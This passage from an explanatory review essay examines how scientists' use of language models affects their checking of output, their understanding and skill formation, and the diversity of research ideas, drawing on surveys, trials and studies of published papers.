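The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The survey also cannot measure how many errors they missed, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. Two scientists may each spend an hour checking, one by reading the cited papers and the other by clicking links, and someone who hardly checks may report the largest saving.

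Usage records avoid some of these problems. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They therefore do not simply accept every answer, and they put more effort into harder requests.

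However, a scientist who sends a follow-up request is asking the model to check its own answer. The records don't show whether the scientist opened the cited paper, or why nobody followed up on the other two-thirds of requests. The first answer may have been good enough, the scientist may have checked it elsewhere, or nobody may have checked it.

Liao and colleagues also surveyed some of the participants. The most common complaint, raised by 45.4% of respondents, was the time needed to check and correct output, according to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*科学家拿AI干什么*, 2026). Respondents still estimated that writing research software without AI would take 2.83 times as long. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates. He argues that people judge their own productivity poorly and that AI enthusiasts judge it worse (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026).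 The participants had all signed up for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably already keen on AI.

The savings may also come mostly from easy cases. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. Scientists used Claude most for work it already did well and less for the problems they considered hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Savings on that work are no reason to expect the same savings on hard problems.

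### An illustration of screening

In an invented example, a model writes 100 proposals, of which 10 are good and 90 are bad. A reviewer accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, which gives 8 good proposals and 18 bad ones. So 8 of the 26 accepted proposals, or 31%, are good.

Suppose the prose becomes more fluent while the ideas stay the same, and the reviewer now accepts 40% of the bad proposals. She accepts the same 8 good ones and 36 bad ones, so only 8 of 44, or 18%, are good. To her, it seems that she has found more promising proposals than before.

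The extra mistakes add laboratory time. At 103 hours per idea, the figure from Si and colleagues' execution study, the reviewer's laboratory would spend about 335 hours for each good idea in the first case and about 567 in the second.

A better model would also produce more good ideas. The table shows what happens if it doubles their number.

| Good proposals in 100 | Share of bad ones accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good as a share of accepted |
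|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 10 | 40% | 8 | 36 | 18% |
| 20 | 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | 16 | 32 | 33% |

If a better model produces twice as many good ideas and the reviewer screens them just as carefully, half of the proposals she accepts are good. If the model's prose also makes her accept bad ideas twice as often, the share is 33%, hardly more than at the start. She finds 16 good ideas instead of 8, but her laboratory has to test 48 proposals to get them. Whether a better model saves work therefore depends on whether its ideas improve faster than its ability to make bad ideas look good.

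### Why people accept weak output

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence justifies. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid often missed events that it failed to flag, although the instruments showed them. Many also followed its advice when the instruments contradicted it. The ecologist could similarly never look for an important paper that her search tool missed, or repeat a claim from a summary although the abstract in front of her contains a narrower one.

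Automation bias is partly a response to a tool's good record. A researcher has to check an average of 20 claims to find one error if 95% of the tool's claims are right, and 100 if 99% are right. Since she finds no error in most of the claims she checks, she is tempted to stop checking, and if she does, she is less likely to catch the errors that remain.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, review experiments showing that people trust AI more when a task seems objective, calls for deliberation rather than intuition, or is one where human bias would be unwelcome. People also trust it more when they have a heavy workload and when the task gets harder. A literature review with a deadline fits this description. Messeri and Crockett infer that science is "ripe for trust in AI".

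Fluency is another reason. A clear, well-organised account of a mechanism used to be a fair sign that the writer had studied it, because it was hard to write one otherwise, but a model can write one about anything. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred simple, broad and quantitative explanations, even though such explanations can make people feel they understand more than they do. The invented 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper has this appeal because an exact figure looks measured. The Muon paper warns of "closure failure", in which a manuscript's wording treats a question as settled before anyone has verified the answer.

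Models can also argue either side of a question. In *The sophist in the server*, Colangelo and Galli (2026) describe asking a model to explain a biological puzzle that had long troubled them. It gave a polished mechanism, then argued the opposite just as readily and confidently when they asked. If a model can defend a false explanation as well as a true one, the quality of its defence is no evidence for either. The ecologist has to check what facts she can in the argument, such as when traffic builds up on Sundays.

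Colangelo and Galli's essay rests on their own experience and doesn't measure how often this happens. They also suggest that a researcher can ask the model for incompatible hypotheses, or for the best case against its own proposal. The ecologist might then learn that birds could form their habits over weeks. She would have more to read, but she would be less likely to assume that a well-argued explanation is the only one.

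### Trust and effort in experiments

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 758 management consultants. One task required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, which contained details that changed the conclusion. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. The researchers had chosen this task because the model did badly at it, and on other tasks the consultants worked faster and better with the model. The result shows that skilled people can fail to notice when they have reached a task where the model will mislead them.

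In a 2025 survey, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used generative AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The workers also described moving from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. However, they were judging their own thinking, and some may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought anyway.

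In a 2024 experiment by Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, university students used either ChatGPT or a search engine to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. The ChatGPT group reported a lower cognitive load but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, counts this among the early signs that relying on models reduces engagement, but calls the research very new and preliminary. The model reduced the students' mental work in this case, and they do not seem to have spent the saved effort on checking.

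Working scientists know more than these students and have more to lose from a mistake. In the OpenAI records, they do appear to adjust their effort to the difficulty of the task. But expertise doesn't fully protect them. In Si and colleagues' studies, specialists overrated the model's proposals without knowing which ones came from a model, so persuasive writing is a likelier cause than trust in machines.

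### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett argue that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions, which are false beliefs about how much one understands or has considered.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil that established it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, then rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four of them. The effect was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures.

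Other people's knowledge can produce the same illusion. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people felt that they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, as did students who answered test questions with AI help. After reading the model's account of the rush hour, the ecologist may feel that she understands dawn song. She could test whether she does by putting the model's answer away and explaining how a blackbird would learn when the traffic starts.

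Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, describes a habit that could contribute to this illusion. While working on a thesis, he spent hours asking models for explanations and frameworks, felt well informed, and wrote little. In his proposed model, fluent and reassuring answers raise perceived knowledge, but actual knowledge rises only when a person combines ideas or recalls them with effort, so each easy answer widens the gap. This is a plausible account of his experience, but he has not tested it on anyone else.

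Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. A model's list of 200 hypotheses about blackbirds looks complete, but it may lack the ideas that would come from watching the birds in a park at four in the morning, because the model worked from published papers.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents all of them. A model's ranking of proposals reflects its training text and the answers its developers rewarded, but it looks impartial because no rival ecologist produced it.

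The evidence for these illusions is uneven. Experiments, including some with search engines and AI, support the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett present the other two as dangers they expect to grow as AI spreads through science. They say the risk may be low in some cases, such as when AI writes code that the researcher could have written herself. They also argue that more accurate models would not cure the illusions. They are right about explanatory depth, since a person can misunderstand a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

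*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists have always believed they understand more than they do. Precise mathematical models make this worse, because a model that predicts something well also seems to explain it. If so, AI adds to an old problem, and a fair test would compare researchers who use AI with those who don't, rather than with an ideal scientist with perfect understanding.

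Cruz agrees that some illusions are unavoidable but thinks language models add avoidable ones. She argues that a calculator follows rules anyone can look up, while a language model can give a different plausible answer each time and obscure where it came from. That difference matters for someone checking a literature summary. Her broader claim, that models cannot think because nothing makes them consistent, is harder to accept now that they write long proofs that pass a computer check. But the danger to the researcher's own understanding doesn't depend on whether the model can think.

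Two more replies to Shiffrin and colleagues bear on AI. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientists can treat every explanation as provisional and expose their illusions through formal models and preregistration (recording a prediction and an analysis plan before seeing the data). If the ecologist studying blackbirds writes down in advance what an unchanged Sunday chorus would mean, she can't later use a model to explain it away. Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, think that many illusions come from unclear questions rather than overconfidence alone. A model might predict when blackbirds sing without showing what would happen if the city dimmed its lamps, so a researcher needs to decide which she wants to know.

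*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026) responds to Messeri and Crockett and puts less weight on what the researcher believes. A university or journal may accept a text as a research achievement because it looks finished, even if everyone involved knows how a language model works. But a researcher who overrates her understanding may do little damage if she labels the output as a lead and keeps the counterexamples with it. For example, the ecologist could be quite wrong about how well she understands dawn song and still write, above the rush-hour proposal, that nobody has tested it and that an unchanged Sunday chorus would not settle much.

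## Do researchers lose skills, or fail to gain them?

Nobody has run an experiment on whether language models make working scientists worse at forming hypotheses. The evidence comes from other people doing other tasks, such as doctors looking for growths in the bowel, engineers learning a programming tool, and paid online participants adding fractions. Most of these studies found that people did worse, or no better, once the AI was taken away, though one found that they learned more with it. The evidence of risk is stronger for people still learning a skill than for people who already have it.

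### Why effort matters

A student can do well on an exercise today and be unable to repeat it next month. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, how well people do while practising, from learning, what they can still do later and on new problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses this distinction to review the evidence on AI. Practice that feels harder often builds more lasting skill, because people have to recall things and find their own mistakes. Psychologists call such challenges "desirable difficulties".

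Suppose a doctoral student studying city blackbirds wants to separate the effect of traffic noise from that of street lighting. He plans to compare loud streets with quiet ones, but notices that the loud streets are also the brightest, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. After an afternoon of struggling with the problem, he thinks of comparing Sundays with weekdays. A model could have suggested that test in a minute, and his proposal would have been just as good. But he would have had no practice in noticing when two causes occur together, which he needs to judge the next proposal.

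An experienced ecologist has noticed such things many times and loses little by skipping one bad afternoon. Her risk is deskilling, the slower loss of skills she already has. But expertise is limited to particular subjects, and Fan counts a professional who is learning an unfamiliar tool as a learner. An ecologist with twenty years of fieldwork is a beginner when she takes up acoustics, and she is most likely to want a model's help there.

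### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced image-recognition software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

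Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the decline. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the doctors also had the software on some days and not on others. They may have kept their skill but paid less attention on the days without help. Budzyń and colleagues mention lower motivation and focus.

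A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was not significantly higher than at the start once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so rivalry between separate research groups does not explain the different results.

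The results also conflict less than they seem to. The studies counted slightly different things, but a fall from 28% to about 24% would be within both studies' margins of error. And the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

Even a confirmed fall would be weak evidence about scientists' ability to form hypotheses. Spotting a growth is a quick visual task that these doctors repeat all the time, while a scientist may form a hypothesis worth testing only a few times a year. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of desk work by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team. Accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Scientists have had ChatGPT for only four years, so a similar loss of skill among them might not show yet.

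### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trials, three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the correct solution already loaded, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The other two experiments had much the same design. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

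| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The way the researchers excluded participants probably inflated the 16-point gap in the first experiment. They removed people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first without help. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

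The participants had more likely lost patience than skill, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel slower. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. But the participants were paid the same whatever they answered, and some may have seen no reason to continue without the assistant. Scientists whose careers depend on the work have more reason to continue, so these trials are a poor guide to how much skill they would lose by using a model. The trials are more relevant to persistence, since a researcher may be stuck for days before finding a good hypothesis.

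The assistant had the right answers, so errors cannot explain the harm. How people used it seems to matter more. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well in the opening test, but people chose how to use the assistant, and more determined people may have preferred hints.

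Maier and colleagues set similar problems in a preregistered experiment with 704 people and found no significant harm from merely having access to an assistant. Participants who had practised with one solved 62% of the final problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised without one. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when asked, and fewer than 40% of people ever asked for it.

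### Engineers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people whose situation is more like a researcher's. They gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half of the engineers had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

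The engineers with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the engineers without it. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors while working and had to fix them.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant. Engineers who had it write the code, handed over more and more of the work, or sent it one bug after another had average scores between 24% and 39%. Those who asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or questioned the code afterwards until they understood it had average scores between 65% and 86%. Each average comes from only a few of the 26 engineers, who again chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

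This trial applies better than the others to a researcher learning a new method to test an idea. The engineers were professionals doing realistic work, and a researcher checking a model's hypothesis also needs to find errors. But the engineers took the quiz right after a single session, and a month of using Trio might have closed the gap in scores. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library, which is very different from the ability to come up with an idea worth testing.

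### Students who learned more, and less

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI access helped undergraduates with a task much like reading into a new field. The students learned about an unfamiliar topic under supervision and wrote an analytical essay, with or without AI. Those with AI access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who had asked AI for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. However, Contractor and Reyes also found more rule-breaking on the first test among students with AI access, which may have raised their scores.

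Other studies of students are less encouraging. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied with or without ChatGPT. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students with AI help got better marks for homework on mathematical proofs, but it detected no advantage when they took the exam without AI.

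*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a large online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, the time students spent on word problems, which a chatbot could solve, fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, which it could not. The drop occurred only when students were unsupervised. Fan reports that students' later results in supervised tests also declined.

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 graduates logic puzzles and let some of them ask a simulated AI for part of the solution. Heavy users later placed 4.15 of six objects correctly, against 4.99 for people who had started at the same level and used no AI. Light users did at least as well as similar people without AI. In another puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when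 it cost them less. Those with AI also seemed to improve less than those without it, though the evidence was weak.

Fan concludes that the effects on later unaided work range from clearly harmful to clearly helpful, and tend to be better when people did more of the thinking themselves. This is the best reading of the studies so far, but people usually chose how much to do, so their motivation and ability could explain part of the pattern.

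### Graduate students and supervisors

Most direct evidence from research training comes from people's own accounts. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 Reddit threads about graduate research involving computing. Commenters objected less to using models than to accepting their output without inspection. Several warned that students who hand over debugging, reading or checking sources don't learn to do these tasks, and one wrote that "you can't outsource the struggle and still get the skill". Some said they compromised by writing the code that determined whether the results were right and leaving the routine parts to the model.

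The threads show what worries people, but they don't measure anyone's skill, and the people who post on such forums may not be typical. A few students with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said that models helped them do research work they would otherwise struggle to do, a use that studies of overreliance tend to miss.

The Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily (2026), in *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化*, asked researchers whether AI would erode research ability. Luo Tao, who studies a kind of concrete used in dams, sees more and more graduate students asking a model for topics and "innovations" before they write a thesis proposal. Luo finds that most of the suggestions rearrange existing work, whereas the best questions in the field start on site, with an odd crack or an unexplained reading. This is the closest anyone comes to describing never-skilling in hypothesis generation, but it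 is one supervisor's impression, and students were already choosing unoriginal topics before chatbots existed.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Chen Xiaole, another of the researchers in Guangming Daily, denies that AI causes deskilling and thinks research skill is changing as the tools change. Chen looks for useful peptides (short chains of amino acids) in natural materials. Isolating one used to take weeks or months, and a sample could yield over a hundred candidate sequences, which researchers had to work through one by one. AI now indicates early which are worth pursuing, so researchers can spend more time on judgement.

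There is a good case for accepting the loss of some skills. Satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction, and most of them seem happy to use it anyway. Scientists have given up many skills, including long calculations by hand, without becoming worse scientists. If models take over searching and drafting, the skills that matter most could be choosing a question and judging the answers.

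However, researchers still need some of the old skills to judge answers. Suppose the ecologist lets software pick out the blackbirds in her recordings. It doesn't matter if she forgets how to label recordings quickly. But if she can no longer tell a blackbird from a robin by ear, she won't notice when the software mistakes robins, which often sing at night under street lamps, for early blackbirds. She would then have false evidence for the lighting explanation. Miao Dongjing, a measurement scientist quoted in Guangming Daily, thinks that people who habitually accept AI output lose their sense of where a mistake might be before they lose the ability to correct it.

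The ecologist doesn't need to keep every skill that the software replaces. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that researchers must be able to understand, justify and defend their claims, but need not be able to produce each result from scratch. By that standard, she should keep her ability to recognise birdsong but can let her labelling slow down. Researchers also need to keep fewer skills where computers can check the work, as they can with mathematical proofs, but there is no comparable check for whether an ecologist's question was a good one.

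### Is writing a form of thinking?

The same question arises about writing. Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, argue that scientists shouldn't hand their writing over to models, because writing is a way of thinking. It makes authors put their evidence in order and turn vague insights into explicit claims. An author who lets a model do this may never notice gaps in the argument.

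In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth describes a scientist trying to write the aims page of a grant application. Logic that had seemed sound fails once it is written down, and after an hour the scientist realizes that what looked like a wording problem is a problem with the idea. One theory is that much of people's understanding is implicit, and they can examine it only after putting it into sentences. Decades of research also show that students learn more about a subject when they write about it than when they only study it.

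A common and persuasive argument is that scientists can work out an idea by putting it into words in any way, not only by writing. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed much of their psychology on long walks, and a scientist who defends a plan at a lab meeting also has to make it explicit. But this doesn't justify asking a model for a draft. An ecologist who argues for a hypothesis while a model raises objections is still doing the explaining, which she no longer does if she asks the model to write the case for her.

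Another reply is about fairness, since many scientists have to publish in a second language and readers hold their English against them. Requarth cites a study in which researchers who adopted language models posted a third to a half more papers, with the largest gains among non-native speakers of English. Posting more papers doesn't prove that they think better, but the unfairness is real, and Bietti and Bangerter accept AI as language support. A scientist could write the argument in her first language and have a model translate it, and she would still get most of the benefit of writing.

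Requarth used to recommend skipping the pointless struggle and keeping the useful kind, but now doubts that people can tell which is which. A writer may be stuck because she is tired, can't find a word, or has a gap in her reasoning, and all three feel the same at the time. People also misjudge what teaches them. In one experiment, participants learned to recognise painters' styles much better when the examples were mixed than when grouped by painter, yet 78% thought that grouping had worked as well or better.

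This evidence does not show what happens to scientists. In a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who had used a language model to write essays were less able to quote what they had just written. Mirończuk treats the result as exploratory, partly because a later comparison included only 18 people. Requarth thinks a proper trial on scientists would be nearly impossible, since nobody could make established researchers write their own grant applications, or outsource them, for ten years.

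### What reduces the harm

*Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to hypothesis generation. Wong and Qiu asked 196 university students to improve a product. One group worked alone, another used ChatGPT freely, and a third had to come up with its own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them. The group that used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions. All three groups then had to invent a product without AI. The students who had thought first did best, and the other two groups did about equally well.

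Free use therefore helped students temporarily and did them no lasting harm. Thinking first didn't help them on the day, but they later had better ideas of their own. Inventing a product, like forming a hypothesis, has no single right answer. But an inventor doesn't have to fit the idea to existing evidence or work out how to disprove it, and one exercise can't show whether the advantage would last through a doctorate. The procedure takes so little effort that it is worth trying anyway. The doctoral student could write down three explanations for the early singing, with a test for each, before he opens the model.

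Software can also encourage people to do more of the work themselves. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher on practice problems, with no detectable loss or clear gain on the exam.

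Withholding help can go too far. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, students who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than students who were told what to change. Having AI comment on a person's own attempt looks more promising. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. A researcher could similarly write a proposal herself and then ask a model for objections.

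Maier and colleagues tried to change people's habits without restricting the assistant. After each fraction problem, some participants saw a short message about how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. This metacognitive feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a later problem alone by about half, though both results only just reached statistical significance. The feedback mainly reduced repeated requests. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without.

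Even so, participants who received feedback did only about as well on the final test as those who had never had AI. Maier and colleagues also offered some people more points for doing more of the work themselves. This made them use the assistant less but did not improve their later results.

People may not choose AI tools that make them think first. Requarth describes experiments at Harvard in which users had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. They relied on the AI less when it was wrong, but they liked the most effective designs least, so Requarth expects easier tools to win in the market. A supervisor can still ask to see a student's own written hypotheses before discussing the model's. Mirończuk suggests that an independent first attempt is most valuable for people who are still learning their discipline.

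## What happens to science when many researchers use the same models?

A language model can help every researcher who uses it and still leave their field worse off. Researchers who take ideas from similar models may test fewer different explanations as a group, and researchers who work faster may have less reason to finish each project properly. In experiments, people who use AI produce more similar ideas, but the effect is small, and studies of published papers disagree about whether science as a whole has narrowed. The argument about poorly finished projects rests mainly on a mathematical model.

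### Good for each laboratory, bad for the field

In a hypothetical case, ten laboratories want to explain why city blackbirds sing early. There are 20 plausible explanations, only one of which is true, and each laboratory can test only one. Because the researchers differ so much in training and hunches, their choices are effectively random. Each laboratory has a 5% chance of testing the true explanation. Together they test about eight different explanations, so the chance that at least one laboratory tests the true one is 40%.

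Now suppose all ten laboratories ask the same model, and it recommends the same three explanations to each of them. A laboratory that tests one of the three raises its chance of testing the true explanation from 5% to 8%. But the ten laboratories together now test only three explanations, so the chance that any of them tests the true one falls to 24%.

This is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas across a group even where each person's output improves. A single laboratory has little reason to resist it, because ignoring the model would lower its own odds of success. A much better model could make up for the lost variety, but each of its three top-ranked explanations would need about a 13% chance of being right for the group to do as well as before. The repeated tests also have some value, because laboratories testing the same explanation can catch one another's mistakes. Real scientists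 also never chose at random, because they read the same journals and go to the same conferences.

Models give similar advice to different people partly because of their training text. If most papers on dawn song discuss street lighting, a model will tend to suggest lighting to anyone who asks about dawn song. Using the same model to rank ideas narrows the choice further. Two ecologists may start with different lists of 200 ideas, but similar ideas will rise to the top of each.

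Using different companies' models may not add much variety. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were more alike than the people's. When Wenger and Kenett made the models' word choices more random, the models produced nonsense. Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues also found that models from different companies converge on similar answers, according to the technology site The Decoder. The team suspects shared data, training on other models' output, or similar post-training, but hasn't established which.

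### Experiments with and without AI

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more alike. The difference in similarity was less than one point on a scale where stories written without AI averaged about 90.

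Many similar experiments followed. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI made work more similar by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. Roughly, this means that a random piece made with AI would resemble the rest of its group more than a random piece made without AI would resemble its own group about 59% of the time. If AI had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

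The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Forming a hypothesis about blackbirds is also a defined problem, because the hypothesis has to fit what is already known. A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, though de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. The studies covered ideas, designs and creative writing. Scientists' specialist knowledge could make them less dependent on a model's suggestions, or quicker to agree on the same one.

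Estimates of the effect have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated the loss of variety at 0.863 standard deviations, but from only six results. The loss can be much larger when models work alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that models' own ideas were less varied than people's in all five datasets, and by more than five standard deviations in one. People who work with a model seem to add much of the variety that it lacks.

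How people set up the model also matters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment that drew its AI ideas from a varied set of personas. With 97 writers, the researchers found no significant loss of variety, and their margin of error rules out a loss as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found.

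Small effects could still add up across millions of users. Adhikari cites a study by Moon and colleagues in which each extra essay by ChatGPT added fewer new ideas to a collection than one by a person, and the gap widened as the collection grew. A feedback loop could also form if people write text that resembles a model's and developers train the next model on it. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in records of real GPT use. They found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after some new versions were released, but diversity rose in other periods.

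### Do papers that use AI cover less ground?

The largest study of this question is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in 2026. The researchers trained a program to recognise from titles and abstracts whether a paper used AI. They ran it on 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, and it classified 310,957 as using AI. They then converted each paper into numbers, much as retrieval systems do, and measured how widely random batches of papers were spread.

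Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think scientists are concentrating on popular problems without engaging with each other's work.

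Individual scientists have good reasons to follow their peers in using AI. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but their comparison doesn't support that claim. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have caused natural science as a whole to lose 4.63% of its range. Papers that share any tool may also be more alike than papers in general. Papers that use electron microscopes presumably cover less ground than a random sample of papers, but that wouldn't show that the microscope had narrowed science.

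Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that a topic's funding and original impact explained almost none of the pattern. Scientists in those areas may have taken up AI because it suited problems they were already working on, in which case they would have studied the same topics without it. Or AI may have caused the narrowing by drawing scientists away from questions with little data. To find out which, researchers would have to compare what scientists studied before and after they took up AI with what similar scientists studied over the same years without it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

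Most of the AI in these papers was also not a language model. The most common methods included older ones for finding patterns in measurements or images, which need existing data, whereas a language model can suggest a question that nobody has collected data on. Hao and colleagues found a similar narrowing in papers from 2023 onwards, but call that result preliminary. They also found that the papers citing a given AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, so AI papers don't seem to lead only to narrow follow-up work.

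Better evidence of cause comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and it suggests that AI can widen research rather than narrow it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that already had a known structure when AlphaFold appeared with proteins that did not. After AlphaFold supplied predicted structures for the second group, basic research on those proteins grew by 15–40% relative to research on the first. The study found no such shift in early drug development. If scientists go where the data are, as Hao and colleagues argue, AI can widen science by producing data on neglected subjects, but a chatbot that summarises existing papers doesn't produce such data.

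### Have published papers become more alike?

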